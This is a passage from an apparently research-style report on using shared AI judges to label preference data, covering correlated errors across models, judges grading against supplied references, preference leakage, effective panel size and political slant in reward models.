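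Their proposed fix, Soft Preference Learning, makes the strength of the effect adjustable. They blame the KL penalty for the loss of variety, which is slightly misleading, since without any penalty the optimum would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer. Their real complaint is that one coefficient does two jobs. The penalty keeps the policy close to text that the reference model finds likely, and it also keeps the policy's answers varied. They separate the two:

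maximise E[r(y)] + α H(π) − β H(π, π_ref)

Here H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which measures how varied its answers are, and H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is low when the reference model assigns those answers high probability. The optimum is now proportional to π_ref^(β/α) · p^(1/α). If α = 1 and the reference model gives two answers equal probability, a 60:40 preference yields a 60:40 mix of answers.

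Slocum and colleagues tried this on Mistral-7B, a small open model. Some of the tests used UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4. After ordinary DPO, the model's confidence was a poorer guide to its accuracy on TruthfulQA and MMLU, two multiple-choice tests of factual knowledge, than it had been before preference training. Raising α made confidence a better guide than it had been before that training and left accuracy about the same. With 128 attempts at each problem, the new method solved 10 per cent more of the hardest school mathematics problems than DPO did. DPO did best on easy and medium problems, and in chat too much variety eventually lowered quality. The best settings lay between ordinary DPO and full proportionality, so a developer who wanted a model to reflect the full range of opinion would have to accept worse performance in other ways.

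### What sharing a labeller adds

If five developers each hire their own raters, each will exaggerate the majority view among those raters, but the majority views may differ between developers. The following numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose 55 per cent of a population thinks a statement is true and 45 per cent thinks it false. Five developers each draw 25 independent raters at random and train their models towards their own panel's majority view. Each panel sides with the larger group about 69 per cent of the time. All five panels reach the same verdict with probability 0.694⁵ + 0.306⁵, or about 16 per cent, so the five models are usually not all trained towards the same view. If all five developers instead use one judge that always gives the same verdict, their models are always trained towards the same view.

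To separate the effect of sharing a judge from the effect of its accuracy, we assume that the larger group is right and that, over many questions of this kind, the shared judge is right exactly as often as one panel. The last column shows the results for a considerably more accurate judge.

| | Five separate panels | One shared judge, right 69% of the time | One shared judge, right 90% of the time |
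|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the wrong label, on average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that all five are wrong | 0.3% | 31% | 10% |
| Chance that the developers disagree | 84% | 0% | 0% |

A shared judge that is as accurate as separate panels causes no more errors in total, but the errors fall on the same questions, which makes it about a hundred times more likely that all five developers are wrong together. A more accurate judge that reduces errors by two thirds still leaves all five wrong together far more often than separate panels would. Users who get different answers from two models have a reason to check them, but they would lose that reason here because the models would always give the same answer.

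However, much of the variety among human panels in this example is sampling noise from their small size, which makes it an unreliable protection against shared errors. If each developer hired 1,000 raters from the same population, all five majorities would agree more than 99 per cent of the time. If that population held a popular misconception, all five models would learn it. Lasting variety requires developers to recruit people who differ in background or expertise, or to give them different instructions. InstructGPT's contractors were hand-picked rather than randomly sampled from a population.

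### More labels and more judges

More labels average out a judge's noise but not its bias. To see by how much, write each score as

score = true quality + b + noise

where b is the judge's systematic error. Averaging n scores with independent noise divides the typical size of the noise by √n and leaves b alone. Suppose a judge overrates confident answers by half a point on a five-point scale, and its scores also scatter randomly by about one point. Over 100 such scores the scatter in the average shrinks to 0.1, and over 10,000 to 0.01, but the average is still half a point too high. Statistical methods can subtract b, but only if somebody first estimates it from labels that deserve more trust.

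Adding different judges helps to the extent that they err differently. Let each of m judges have errors with variance σ², and let every pair of judges have error correlation ρ, which is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they move in perfect step. The errors' sum then has variance mσ² + m(m−1)ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

σ² [ ρ + (1 − ρ)/m ]

Averaging the scores of five judges with unrelated errors leaves 0.20 of a single judge's error variance. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging leaves 0.6 + 0.4/5, or 0.68, and the typical error shrinks by only 18 per cent. A hundred such judges would still leave 0.604. Two judges with a correlation of 0.2 leave 0.60, which is less than any number of judges correlated at 0.6 would leave. A developer assembling a panel should therefore care more about how differently its members err than about how many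 there are. The value of 0.6 is only an illustration, and the correlation between real judges has to be measured.

The formula is also somewhat optimistic because it covers only errors that vary from question to question. If every judge on the panel overrates confident answers by half a point, the panel's average will overrate them by half a point too.

### Lessons from hiring

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that a shock will make the algorithm fail for everyone at once, as a blight can destroy a field planted with one crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that sharing an algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even when there is no shock and the algorithm is better than what it replaces.

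In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm. The evaluators are equally accurate and independent of each other. The algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest candidate on its list who is still available.

The disadvantage of sharing an algorithm falls on the firm that chooses second. It gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own evaluator would have given a fresh opinion on who was best among the remaining candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that two conditions are enough to make sharing harmful. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice must be better on average than its second choice. The firm choosing second must also do better when its rival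 used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that each firm will rationally adopt whatever the other does, even though they would be better off if both kept their human evaluators.

Whether the conditions hold depends on how errors arise. They always hold under the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. Under the Plackett-Luce model, sharing has no effect, and every firm should use the most accurate ranking available. This complicates applying the theorem to preference labels, because the Bradley-Terry model used in RLHF is the two-answer case of Plackett-Luce. But developers assume that model for convenience, and a real judge's errors may not follow it.

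The harm in Kleinberg and Raghavan's worked examples is small. In one with three candidates, the firms' combined result is about 4 per cent worse under the shared algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. They can also construct cases in which sharing turns a gain into a loss, but they say that monoculture does not always do harm. A later analysis of a related hiring market, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), puts a tight bound on the loss and concludes that monoculture in such markets does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Other work on markets with many firms finds a much larger advantage for independent evaluation, because the noise of many separate evaluators cancels out.

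The theorem depends on rivalry, since only one firm can hire a given candidate. Facts are not rival in this way, because five models can all name the correct president without preventing one another from doing so. The main result therefore does not carry over to settled facts, for which everyone should use the most accurate source. The theory is more relevant to a concern that Kleinberg and Raghavan mention in passing and that *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls outcome homogenisation, in which an applicant whom a shared algorithm scores poorly may be rejected everywhere. A true but unfashionable claim could be shut out in the same way if one judge marked it down for every developer.

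Variety is also useful when nobody yet knows the answer. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated research teams making a series of yes-or-no decisions about method, where the value of each decision depends on several others. A team can change one of its own decisions, copy a more successful neighbour, or ask an AI system for advice on part of the problem. When the system gave every team the same advice, the community benefited only if the AI's part of the problem could be separated from the rest and the teams relied on the advice moderately. Otherwise they converged too early on a mediocre approach. Advice fitted to each team's situation helped under a much wider range of conditions, but choosing at random among good recommendations did not reliably help. The simulated system advises scientists and doesn't train models, so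 it is only loosely comparable to a shared labeller, but the result suggests that a labeller applying one standard to every open question could slow the discovery of better answers.

### Repeated rounds of training

Models increasingly learn from text that earlier models wrote, so a small loss of variety in one generation may grow in the next. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether one model or several is better in the long run. They divided a fixed body of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. Each copy trained on its share and then generated new text. Hodel and West pooled and shuffled this output, divided it equally among the copies, and repeated the process for ten rounds. After each round they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, on real Wikipedia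 articles that the models had not trained on.

A single model did best at first because it had all the data, and it kept its lead for three rounds with OPT models and two with GPT-2. Over all ten rounds, four models did best on average, and the best number of models rose further when Hodel and West extended the OPT experiment to 20 rounds. The group of 16 began badly because each model had so little training data, but it improved while the single model got worse. With models nearly three times larger, the best number over ten rounds rose from 4 to 16. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real text in each round narrowed the differences but barely changed the pattern. Adding randomness to the output also barely changed it.

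Dividing the data makes the models different, but it also gives each one less of the degraded text, which could by itself explain some of the benefit. In other trials by Hodel and West, two models trained on different segments did better than two trained on the same segment, and a pair from different families did better than a pair from one family. The differences between models therefore seem to matter as well as the quantity of data. Their explanation is that a model learns little from text that resembles what it has already learned, while another model may learn more from the same text. If so, the benefit depends on models training on each other's output, and a developer that trains only on its own model's output is closer to the single-model case, however many other developers exist.

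This experiment provides rather limited evidence about preference labels. Its models imitate whole passages, so they can learn any error in the text, whereas a preference label only records a choice between existing answers. Perplexity on Wikipedia is also an indirect measure of truth, since a model can predict an encyclopaedia's style well and still get its facts wrong. The largest models had about 350 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

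Adding a selection step brings the mathematics closer to what a judge does. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) represent a model as a normal distribution, or bell curve, in several dimensions. In each round the model generates samples, a selector keeps those closest to its ideal, and the model is refitted to everything kept so far, including the original real data. Without the selector, keeping the old data is enough to preserve variety. At 200 samples a round, their formula gives an expected variance that settles at about 99 per cent of its starting value. With the selector, the average converges on the selector's ideal and the variance falls to zero, quickly at first and then more slowly.

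Qiao and colleagues have in mind hospitals and banks that filter synthetic data against their own incomplete records, but they note that the same mathematics describes deliberate selection by preference. Their result complicates the case for many judges. If five developers each used their own narrow judge, the five models would stay different because each would approach a different ideal, but each would lose its internal variety. Pooling the references slowed this loss in their experiments. Whether developers share one judge or use several in-house ones, such as DeepSeek's, therefore matters less than how much of the world each judge covers. However, the proof assumes that one fixed selector acts on every round, while real developers replace their judges every few months.

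### Mixed signals and correct judges

Real developers also combine a judge's scores with human labels, programs that check answers, and supervised examples. A shared judge's remaining influence depends on how these sources are weighted. Suppose a developer adds the scores of two reward models, giving weight w to one trained on a judge's labels and 1 − w to one trained on human labels. People prefer the true answer 60:40, and the judge prefers the false one by the same margin. If β is 0.1, w is 0.25 and the model is initially equally likely to give either answer, it gives the true answer 88 per cent of the time after training, compared with 98 per cent without the judge. It gives the false answer more often than the true one only if w is greater than 0.5.

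Confidence changes this balance sharply. If the judge prefers the false answer 90:10, the two signals cancel when

(1 − w) ln 1.5 = w ln 9

which gives a w of about 0.16. A sure judge with a sixth of the weight can thus outvote people who are divided, because their disagreement shrinks the gap in score that their reward model learns. This arithmetic is again illustrative, and a developer could prevent the effect by rescaling the two sets of scores.

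The same formulas apply when the judge is right. The exponent that turns a 60:40 lean towards a falsehood into near certainty does the same for a truth, and five developers who share an excellent judge will make fewer mistakes than five with mediocre panels. On questions with a settled answer, sharing the best available judge is probably the sensible policy. Sharing also makes errors easier to correct, since retraining one outdated judge would give every developer better labels for its next model. But someone has to notice the error first, and users have little reason to look for one when all the models agree.

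## How judges decide that an answer is true, and whether their errors coincide

Several widely used judges grade contrary to the reference answer when it contradicts their training, even though the reference is meant to settle the facts. Without a reference, judges accept many wrong answers, and models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes.

### When the reference contradicts the judge

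In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges would grade by a reference answer they would otherwise judge wrong. They replaced the correct reference answers to questions from four public datasets with false ones. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the same dataset, while a plausible swap used a false answer written by GPT-5. For a question about the best goalkeeper, the random swap replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who is not a footballer, and the plausible swap replaced him with Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. The team kept only replacements that all thirteen judges in the test judged wrong.

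Each question came with two answers, each one sentence long. One agreed with the original reference and the other with the replacement. The judges graded both answers against each reference. With Lehmann as the reference, a judge that followed its instructions would pass the Lehmann answer and fail the Buffon one. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the false reference replaced the true one. SciQ contains science questions, and FreshQA mixes stable facts with changing ones.

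| Judge | SciQ, random swap | SciQ, plausible swap | FreshQA, random swap | FreshQA, plausible swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −59.8 | −13.2 | −26.2 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −57.6 | −15.7 | −16.2 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | −49.3 | −19.1 | −28.4 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | −13.8 | −3.5 | −3.8 | +0.1 |
| GPT-4o | −48.7 | −22.0 | −32.8 | −8.4 |
| GPT-5 | −2.3 | −1.3 | −2.4 | −0.3 |

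GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset, so Lee, Hwang and colleagues overstate their results when they describe the drops as substantial for all judges. The version of Qwen3 30B that reasons before answering lost far less than the ordinary version. Some larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same series. GPT-4o, the judge used for the Tülu 3 data, lost between 8 and 49 points.

These figures measure lost accuracy, so they only set limits on how often a judge sided with its own knowledge. A judge that ignored the false reference and graded by the true answer would score zero, while one that marked every answer wrong would score 50 per cent. GPT-4o scored 49.8 per cent on randomly swapped science questions. Across the judges, the worst losses came from marking answers wrong when they matched the false reference. Qwen2.5 72B scored 35.1 per cent, so it must also have marked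 the answer that contradicted the reference correct at least 30 per cent of the time.

The difference matters in GRPO training. A judge that fails every answer in a group only keeps the policy from learning the reference's claim, while a judge that passes an answer contradicting the reference trains the policy toward what the judge had already learned.

To check that conflict with prior knowledge was the cause, the researchers took questions that a judge got wrong and used its own wrong answer as the reference, and the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. When the reference did conflict with the judge's prior knowledge, the loss was larger if the false reference named a famous person and smaller for facts that change quickly. A developer may therefore find it easier to correct a judge on who currently holds an office than on a long-established fact.

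Changing the prompt only partly helped GPT-4o. On science questions with randomly swapped references, firmer instructions reduced its loss from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step raised the loss to 66.2. With plausible swaps on another dataset, PopQA, step-by-step reasoning cut the loss from 10.9 to 2.3. Wrong references in practice are more likely to resemble the plausible swaps, so the random ones exaggerate the everyday problem. A judge that disregards an absurd reference can also protect a model from corrupted data, but a developer who rents such a judge cannot always override it by supplying the answer.

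### Grading without a reference

A judge without a reference answer can mark a wrong answer as wrong only if it recognises the mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much undeserved credit judges give as a result. They put 8,707 hard questions from 14 fields to a range of models, once with multiple-choice options and once without. The multiple-choice version gave each model's true accuracy. Judges then marked the open-ended answers right or wrong using only their own knowledge.

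Qwen2.5 72B, acting as judge, accepted as correct 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model in the same family that had answered only 41 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. It accepted 67 per cent of the answers from Llama 3.1 70B, whose multiple-choice accuracy was 51 per cent. The judge therefore overrated both models and ranked them in the wrong order. The gaps of 30 and 16 points are approximate, because the judged answers were given without the multiple-choice options. However, the models probably did no better without the options, since multiple choice allows lucky guesses.

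Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, show how this kind of inflation arises. They marked models' multiple-choice answers using another model's answers as the key. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one, and it rejects the right answer to any question it gets wrong. The judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. Training a policy on these marks would reward it for repeating the judge's errors and withhold reward for correct answers where the judge is wrong.

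Real judges also see the answer they are grading, which can help them notice a mistake they would have made themselves, but the benefit is limited. *JuICE* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, JudgeBench, on which GPT-4o did only slightly better than chance at choosing between answers to objective reasoning problems.

Newer judge models can still rate answers as more correct than people do. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to grade a university chatbot's answers about exam policy on a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4 had the relevant policy text, and its scores for whether that text supported the answers were within 0.04 points of those from three human raters. Its scores for correctness were 0.20 points higher than theirs. This is weak evidence because the test had only 43 questions.

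Written criteria can replace some of the knowledge a judge lacks. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a judge's scores for professional finance tasks had a correlation of 0.20 with experts' scores without a rubric and 0.63 with one. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study in which reference answers brought a smaller gain, raising agreement with people from a kappa of 0.63–0.68 to 0.69–0.75. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

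### Where judges agree with people

Judges do best on short factual answers with a reference answer to check against. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge and a human annotator following the same guidelines agreed on 98 to 100 per cent of answers, depending on the type of question. Agreement with human evaluators was 88.3 per cent in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which covers Korean legal questions with official answers. In nearly all its errors, the judge failed an answer that people had accepted. The official answers were often brief, and the judge tended to penalise correct details that were missing from them.

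Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, found the same strictness in judges built on 2026 models such as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Across 624 answers, judging by the references passed 5 wrong answers and failed 66 right ones, mostly because the references were incomplete. On 26 answers that were wrong by the references but accepted by human fact-checkers, judges given only the references averaged scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges also given retrieved facts averaged 0.65 to 0.78. A judge can therefore agree closely with a reference and still make many factual errors.

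Results on longer answers are mixed. *BLUEX v2* (2026) uses open questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. Agreement between its two human reviewers had a kappa of 0.82. The judge, given the same rubric, reached 0.69 with one reviewer and 0.64 with the other, and it erred towards leniency. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) found that automatic grades on a Polish legal qualification exam also differed substantially from those of the human examiners.

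Judges can agree with experts even on specialist subjects, though. For *QuArch* (2025), eleven experts in computer architecture graded 925 answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with their consensus 89.4 per cent of the time, close to the 90.9 per cent agreement among the experts themselves. *ICBCBench* (2026) reports that judges using an expert rubric agreed with finance specialists on 73 per cent of comparisons, while the specialists agreed with each other on 71 per cent, but this result comes from only 15 samples. Agreement seems to depend more on having a question or rubric that settles what counts as correct than on how technical the subject is.

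When experts disagree, an AI judge can match their average score without reproducing their disagreement. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes an essay from the Thai bar exam that three human examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. The harshest examiner gave almost no credit because the essay omitted the decisive section of the civil code. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all flagged the omission but scored the essay 5.5, 6 and 5.5. Switching between these companies' models would have changed the label far less than switching between examiners. This is only one essay, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

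### Two ways to measure shared error

Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues therefore count how often two models choose the same wrong option on questions that both get wrong. Goel and colleagues define a score, κ_p, that compares agreement over all questions with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy.

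Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Both are right on 60 questions, each is right on 10 that the other gets wrong, and both are wrong on 20. On 12 of those 20, they choose the same wrong option.

Kim and colleagues' measure is 12/20, or 0.60. If the models picked among the three wrong options at random, it would be about 0.33. The formula for κ_p is

κ_p = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

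Here c_obs is the observed agreement, (60 + 12)/100 = 0.72. Two independent models with 70 per cent accuracy would both be right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 and would choose the same wrong option with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3, so the expected agreement, c_exp, is 0.52. This gives κ_p = 0.20/0.48, or 0.42. Zero would mean no more agreement than independence predicts, and 1 would mean identical answers.

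Kim and colleagues measure how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong, whereas κ_p also depends on how often both are wrong, so the two measures can diverge. If the same two models were both wrong on only 5 questions and chose the same option on 3 of them, Kim and colleagues' figure would still be 0.60, but κ_p would fall to −0.08.

The full version of κ_p uses probabilities instead of single choices. If one model gives Ramaphosa 0.8 and Zuma 0.2, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, their agreement on that question is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.56. c_exp uses the average probability each model gives to correct options instead of its accuracy.

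Kim and colleagues applied their measure to two public leaderboards. On Stanford's, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. On Hugging Face's, which had 349 models and 12,032 questions, mostly with ten options, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Nearly every pair of models gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict.

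A shared developer explains only part of why models make the same errors. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model of the Hugging Face data, a shared company added 6.6 percentage points to a pair's rate of identical errors, and a shared architecture added 7.6. The rate was about 5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Stanford leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added 13.5 points, while a shared company added only 2.2. Using judges from different companies therefore offers less protection against shared errors when all the judges are strong.

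Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the Stanford questions, and on almost all of those they gave the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the two models, so the overlap may reflect links that the public can't see.

Goel and colleagues also found that similarity (κ_p) rose with capability, measured by accuracy, on two broad sets of questions. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. The trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, but we can't tell from this comparison whether the labels, the example answers or something else in that training was responsible.

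Both studies probably overstate shared ignorance somewhat. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even independent test-takers would choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessing predicts. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and two models that give the true answer to a wrongly keyed question appear to share an error. As models improve, such questions make up a larger part of their remaining "errors", which could explain some of the rise in shared errors with capability. Like the Tülu 3 comparison of judges, these tests leave out disputed claims, where political slant may matter.

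### How many independent opinions a panel contains

A developer might hope to cancel out these errors by taking a vote among several judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. Kohli rearranged the averaging formula for correlated errors to give the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

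n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, barely more often than its best member, at 71.8 per cent. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 per cent. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Differences in how much the questions divided people accounted for only 7 to 14 per cent of the shortfall. Two similar datasets gave panel values of 2.35 and 2.48.

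Kohli puts the corresponding value for human annotators at 5.79, which suggests that people's errors vary much more. But the comparison favours people, because the annotators' own majority defined the correct answers, so an error that most of them shared would not have counted as an error. The task also tests judgements about language rather than knowledge of facts, and the panel included no models from 2026.

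Later work in other settings found similar numbers. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check product data for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 on average within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped much more than adding a new prompt. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one beat every individual judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat higher figure of 3.51 independent votes for ten open-weight judges. On UltraFeedback, errors were more strongly correlated within families than across them, but the full panel was worth only 3.36 votes.

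*Agreement Overstates Evidence* also compared two Qwen judges whose training differed only in the random seed. Their errors correlated at only 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, so much of a judge's error is specific to one training run. The second condition for concentrated control, that judges err together, holds to a moderate degree, because today's judges from different companies share many mistakes but also make many different ones.

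### Judges that favour their relatives

Judges also rate a model more highly when it makes the same mistakes they do. Goel and colleagues compared the scores that nine open judges gave 39 models with each model's similarity to the judge, measured by κ_p. The average correlation was 0.84, partly because better models resemble good judges. After they controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. A developer therefore can't remove a judge's bias just by keeping the judge's own answers out of the test.

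Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, show that training can create such a resemblance. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B then learned to imitate one set of answers at a time, which produced three students from each base model. The researchers compared students in pairs on two public sets of chat prompts and asked each teacher to choose the better answers. For teachers i and j, the leakage score is

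½ [ (WR(i,i) − AVG(i)) / AVG(i) + (WR(j,j) − AVG(j)) / AVG(j) ]

WR(i,i) is the win rate that judge i gives its own student, and AVG(i) is the average of that rate and the win rate judge j gives the same student. If each student gets a 60 per cent win rate from its own judge and 40 per cent from the other, the average is 50 per cent and the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20 per cent.

The GPT-4o and Gemini pair scored 23.6 per cent with Mistral students and 27.9 per cent with Qwen students. The Llama and Gemini pair scored 16.4 and 21.9 per cent, while the GPT-4o and Llama pair scored close to zero with both. A score near zero does not prove that the judges were fair, because the formula only detects differences between them and two judges with the same bias would also score zero.

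Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relationship | Example | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o writes the answers and judges | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | GPT-4o's student writes answers for a second student; GPT-4o judges | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | As above, with different prompts | 22.3% |
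| Same company and series | GPT-4o writes; GPT-4 Turbo judges | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | GPT-4o writes; GPT-3.5 Turbo judges | 2.8% |

The preference remained almost as strong after passing through an intermediate student model. A developer that trains on an open model's output could therefore pick up the preferences of a company whose service it has never used, and would have no obvious way of knowing.

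These results come from training students to imitate whole answers. When Li and colleagues instead used DPO, with each judge choosing between two answers the student had written, the leakage score was only 5.2 per cent. Preference labels therefore seem to pass on much less of a judge's taste than example answers do.

The students probably picked up mostly style from the judges, rather than beliefs. Leakage was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. When another model rewrote the students' answers to remove their style but keep their meaning, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers, although a small classifier could tell the three groups of students apart 82 per cent of the time. Preference leakage is therefore a serious problem for leaderboards, but it is little direct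 evidence that a judge spreads its view of the facts.

### From a judge's marks to a trained model

Agreement scores can also overstate how useful a judge is in training. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chat prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, some of which attract better answers than others. GRPO and DPO discard that part of the signal because they use only the differences between answers to the same prompt.

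GPT-5 also gave two answers to the same prompt equal scores in about two thirds of comparisons. Picking its top-scored answer achieved 21 per cent of the possible improvement over a random choice. In a separate test with pairs, asking which answer was better raised the figure from 21 to 61 per cent. So the same model can be a weak or a fairly strong labeller, depending on how the developer asks. Landesberg measured general preference, not factual accuracy, and did not train a model on the scores.

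Goel and colleagues trained models on another model's labels, though these labels were answers to set tasks rather than preferences. They paired small supervisors with larger students in 12 combinations and trained each student on its supervisor's labels for 15 tasks. For comparison, they also trained copies of the students on the true labels. The student answered correctly on 71.9 per cent of test questions where the supervisor was wrong but the copy was right, and on 42.2 per cent of those where the supervisor was right but the copy was wrong. The students learned things from their supervisors that the true labels had not taught the copies, but they did not adopt most of their supervisors' mistakes.

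A judge's error rate is therefore no substitute for the error rate of the models it trains. Students also gained more when their errors differed from the supervisor's, although much of that relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for differences in accuracy. This complicates the link between shared errors and control, because a judge's labels will reinforce a mistake the policy already makes but can't have introduced it. The judge has the most scope to change what the policy asserts where the two disagree.

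## Political and value slant in reward models

Disputed political statements usually mix facts with values, so they have no answer key, unlike the quiz questions used to measure shared errors. Researchers instead compare the scores a reward model gives to opposing statements on the same topic. Several public reward models lean left on this test, and so do models trained only on pairs of true and false statements. The slant varies widely by topic and is not limited to models trained on machine labels.

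### Training on facts, testing on politics

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, ran what seems to be the first direct test of whether rewarding truth also favors one political side. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements, with each pair on the same topic and similar in style and length. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that investing in clean energy will create jobs, and the right-leaning one is that clean energy subsidies distort the market and waste taxpayers' money.

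They first scored these pairs with three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data. All three gave left-leaning statements a higher average score, and the gap was widest in the largest model, UltraRM. UltraRM comes from the UltraFeedback project, so GPT-4's labels may have contributed to the gap. But the three models differ in size, data and training method, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of these.

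Fulay and colleagues then trained new reward models without preference labels, using pairs of one true and one false statement. The pairs came from four datasets: TruthfulQA, SciQ, FEVER (claims about entities in Wikipedia), and about 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that GPT-4 and Gemini had written. The researchers started from three sizes of Pythia, an open series of models, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained each combination of model and dataset five times. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward models gave left-leaning statements a higher average reward than right-leaning ones, and the gap was usually wider in larger models.

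The table shows the slant for each topic, estimated by regression. Each number is the sum of the general coefficient for political leaning and the topic-specific one. Positive numbers mean that the left-leaning statement scored higher.

| Topic | Ordinary reward models | Reward models trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | +1.37 | +0.07 |
| Animal rights | +1.36 | +0.01 |
| Renewable energy | +0.86 | +0.11 |
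| Labour unions | +0.67 | +0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | +0.54 | +0.12 |
| Death penalty | +0.48 | −0.15 |
| Immigration | +0.35 | +0.10 |
| Taxation | −0.13 | −0.03 |

The topic estimates in the first column are about ten times less precise than those in the second, and reward models score on different scales. The sign and order of the estimates are therefore more comparable across the columns than their size.

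The general coefficient for the models trained on facts is only 0.05. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of that size means the left-leaning statement wins 51 per cent of the time. For labour unions, the figure is 56 per cent. Reinforcement learning exaggerates slight preferences like these. If β is 0.1 and the policy is initially equally likely to make either statement, the optimal policy makes the left-leaning one 62 per cent of the time in general and 91 per cent of the time for labour unions. This is only an illustration, since Fulay and colleagues did not train a policy on these rewards and a developer may rescale them.

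### Rival explanations of the slant

Overtly political examples in the factual datasets are an unlikely cause of the slant. Fulay and colleagues searched the datasets with a list of political keywords and read the matches. They found political content in about 2 per cent of TruthfulQA and less than 1 per cent of each other dataset, and they removed these examples before training. A second search, using GPT-3.5 on a sample, also found very little.

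Style is harder to rule out as a cause of the slant. If words such as "not" were more common in both false statements and right-leaning ones, a reward model could penalise right-leaning statements without learning anything about politics. To test for this, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each dataset, using only sequences of up to three words. The classifier trained on the machine-written facts had a slant similar to that of the neural models, so style probably explains that part of the result. The scores of the other three classifiers had no clear relation to the neural models' scores.

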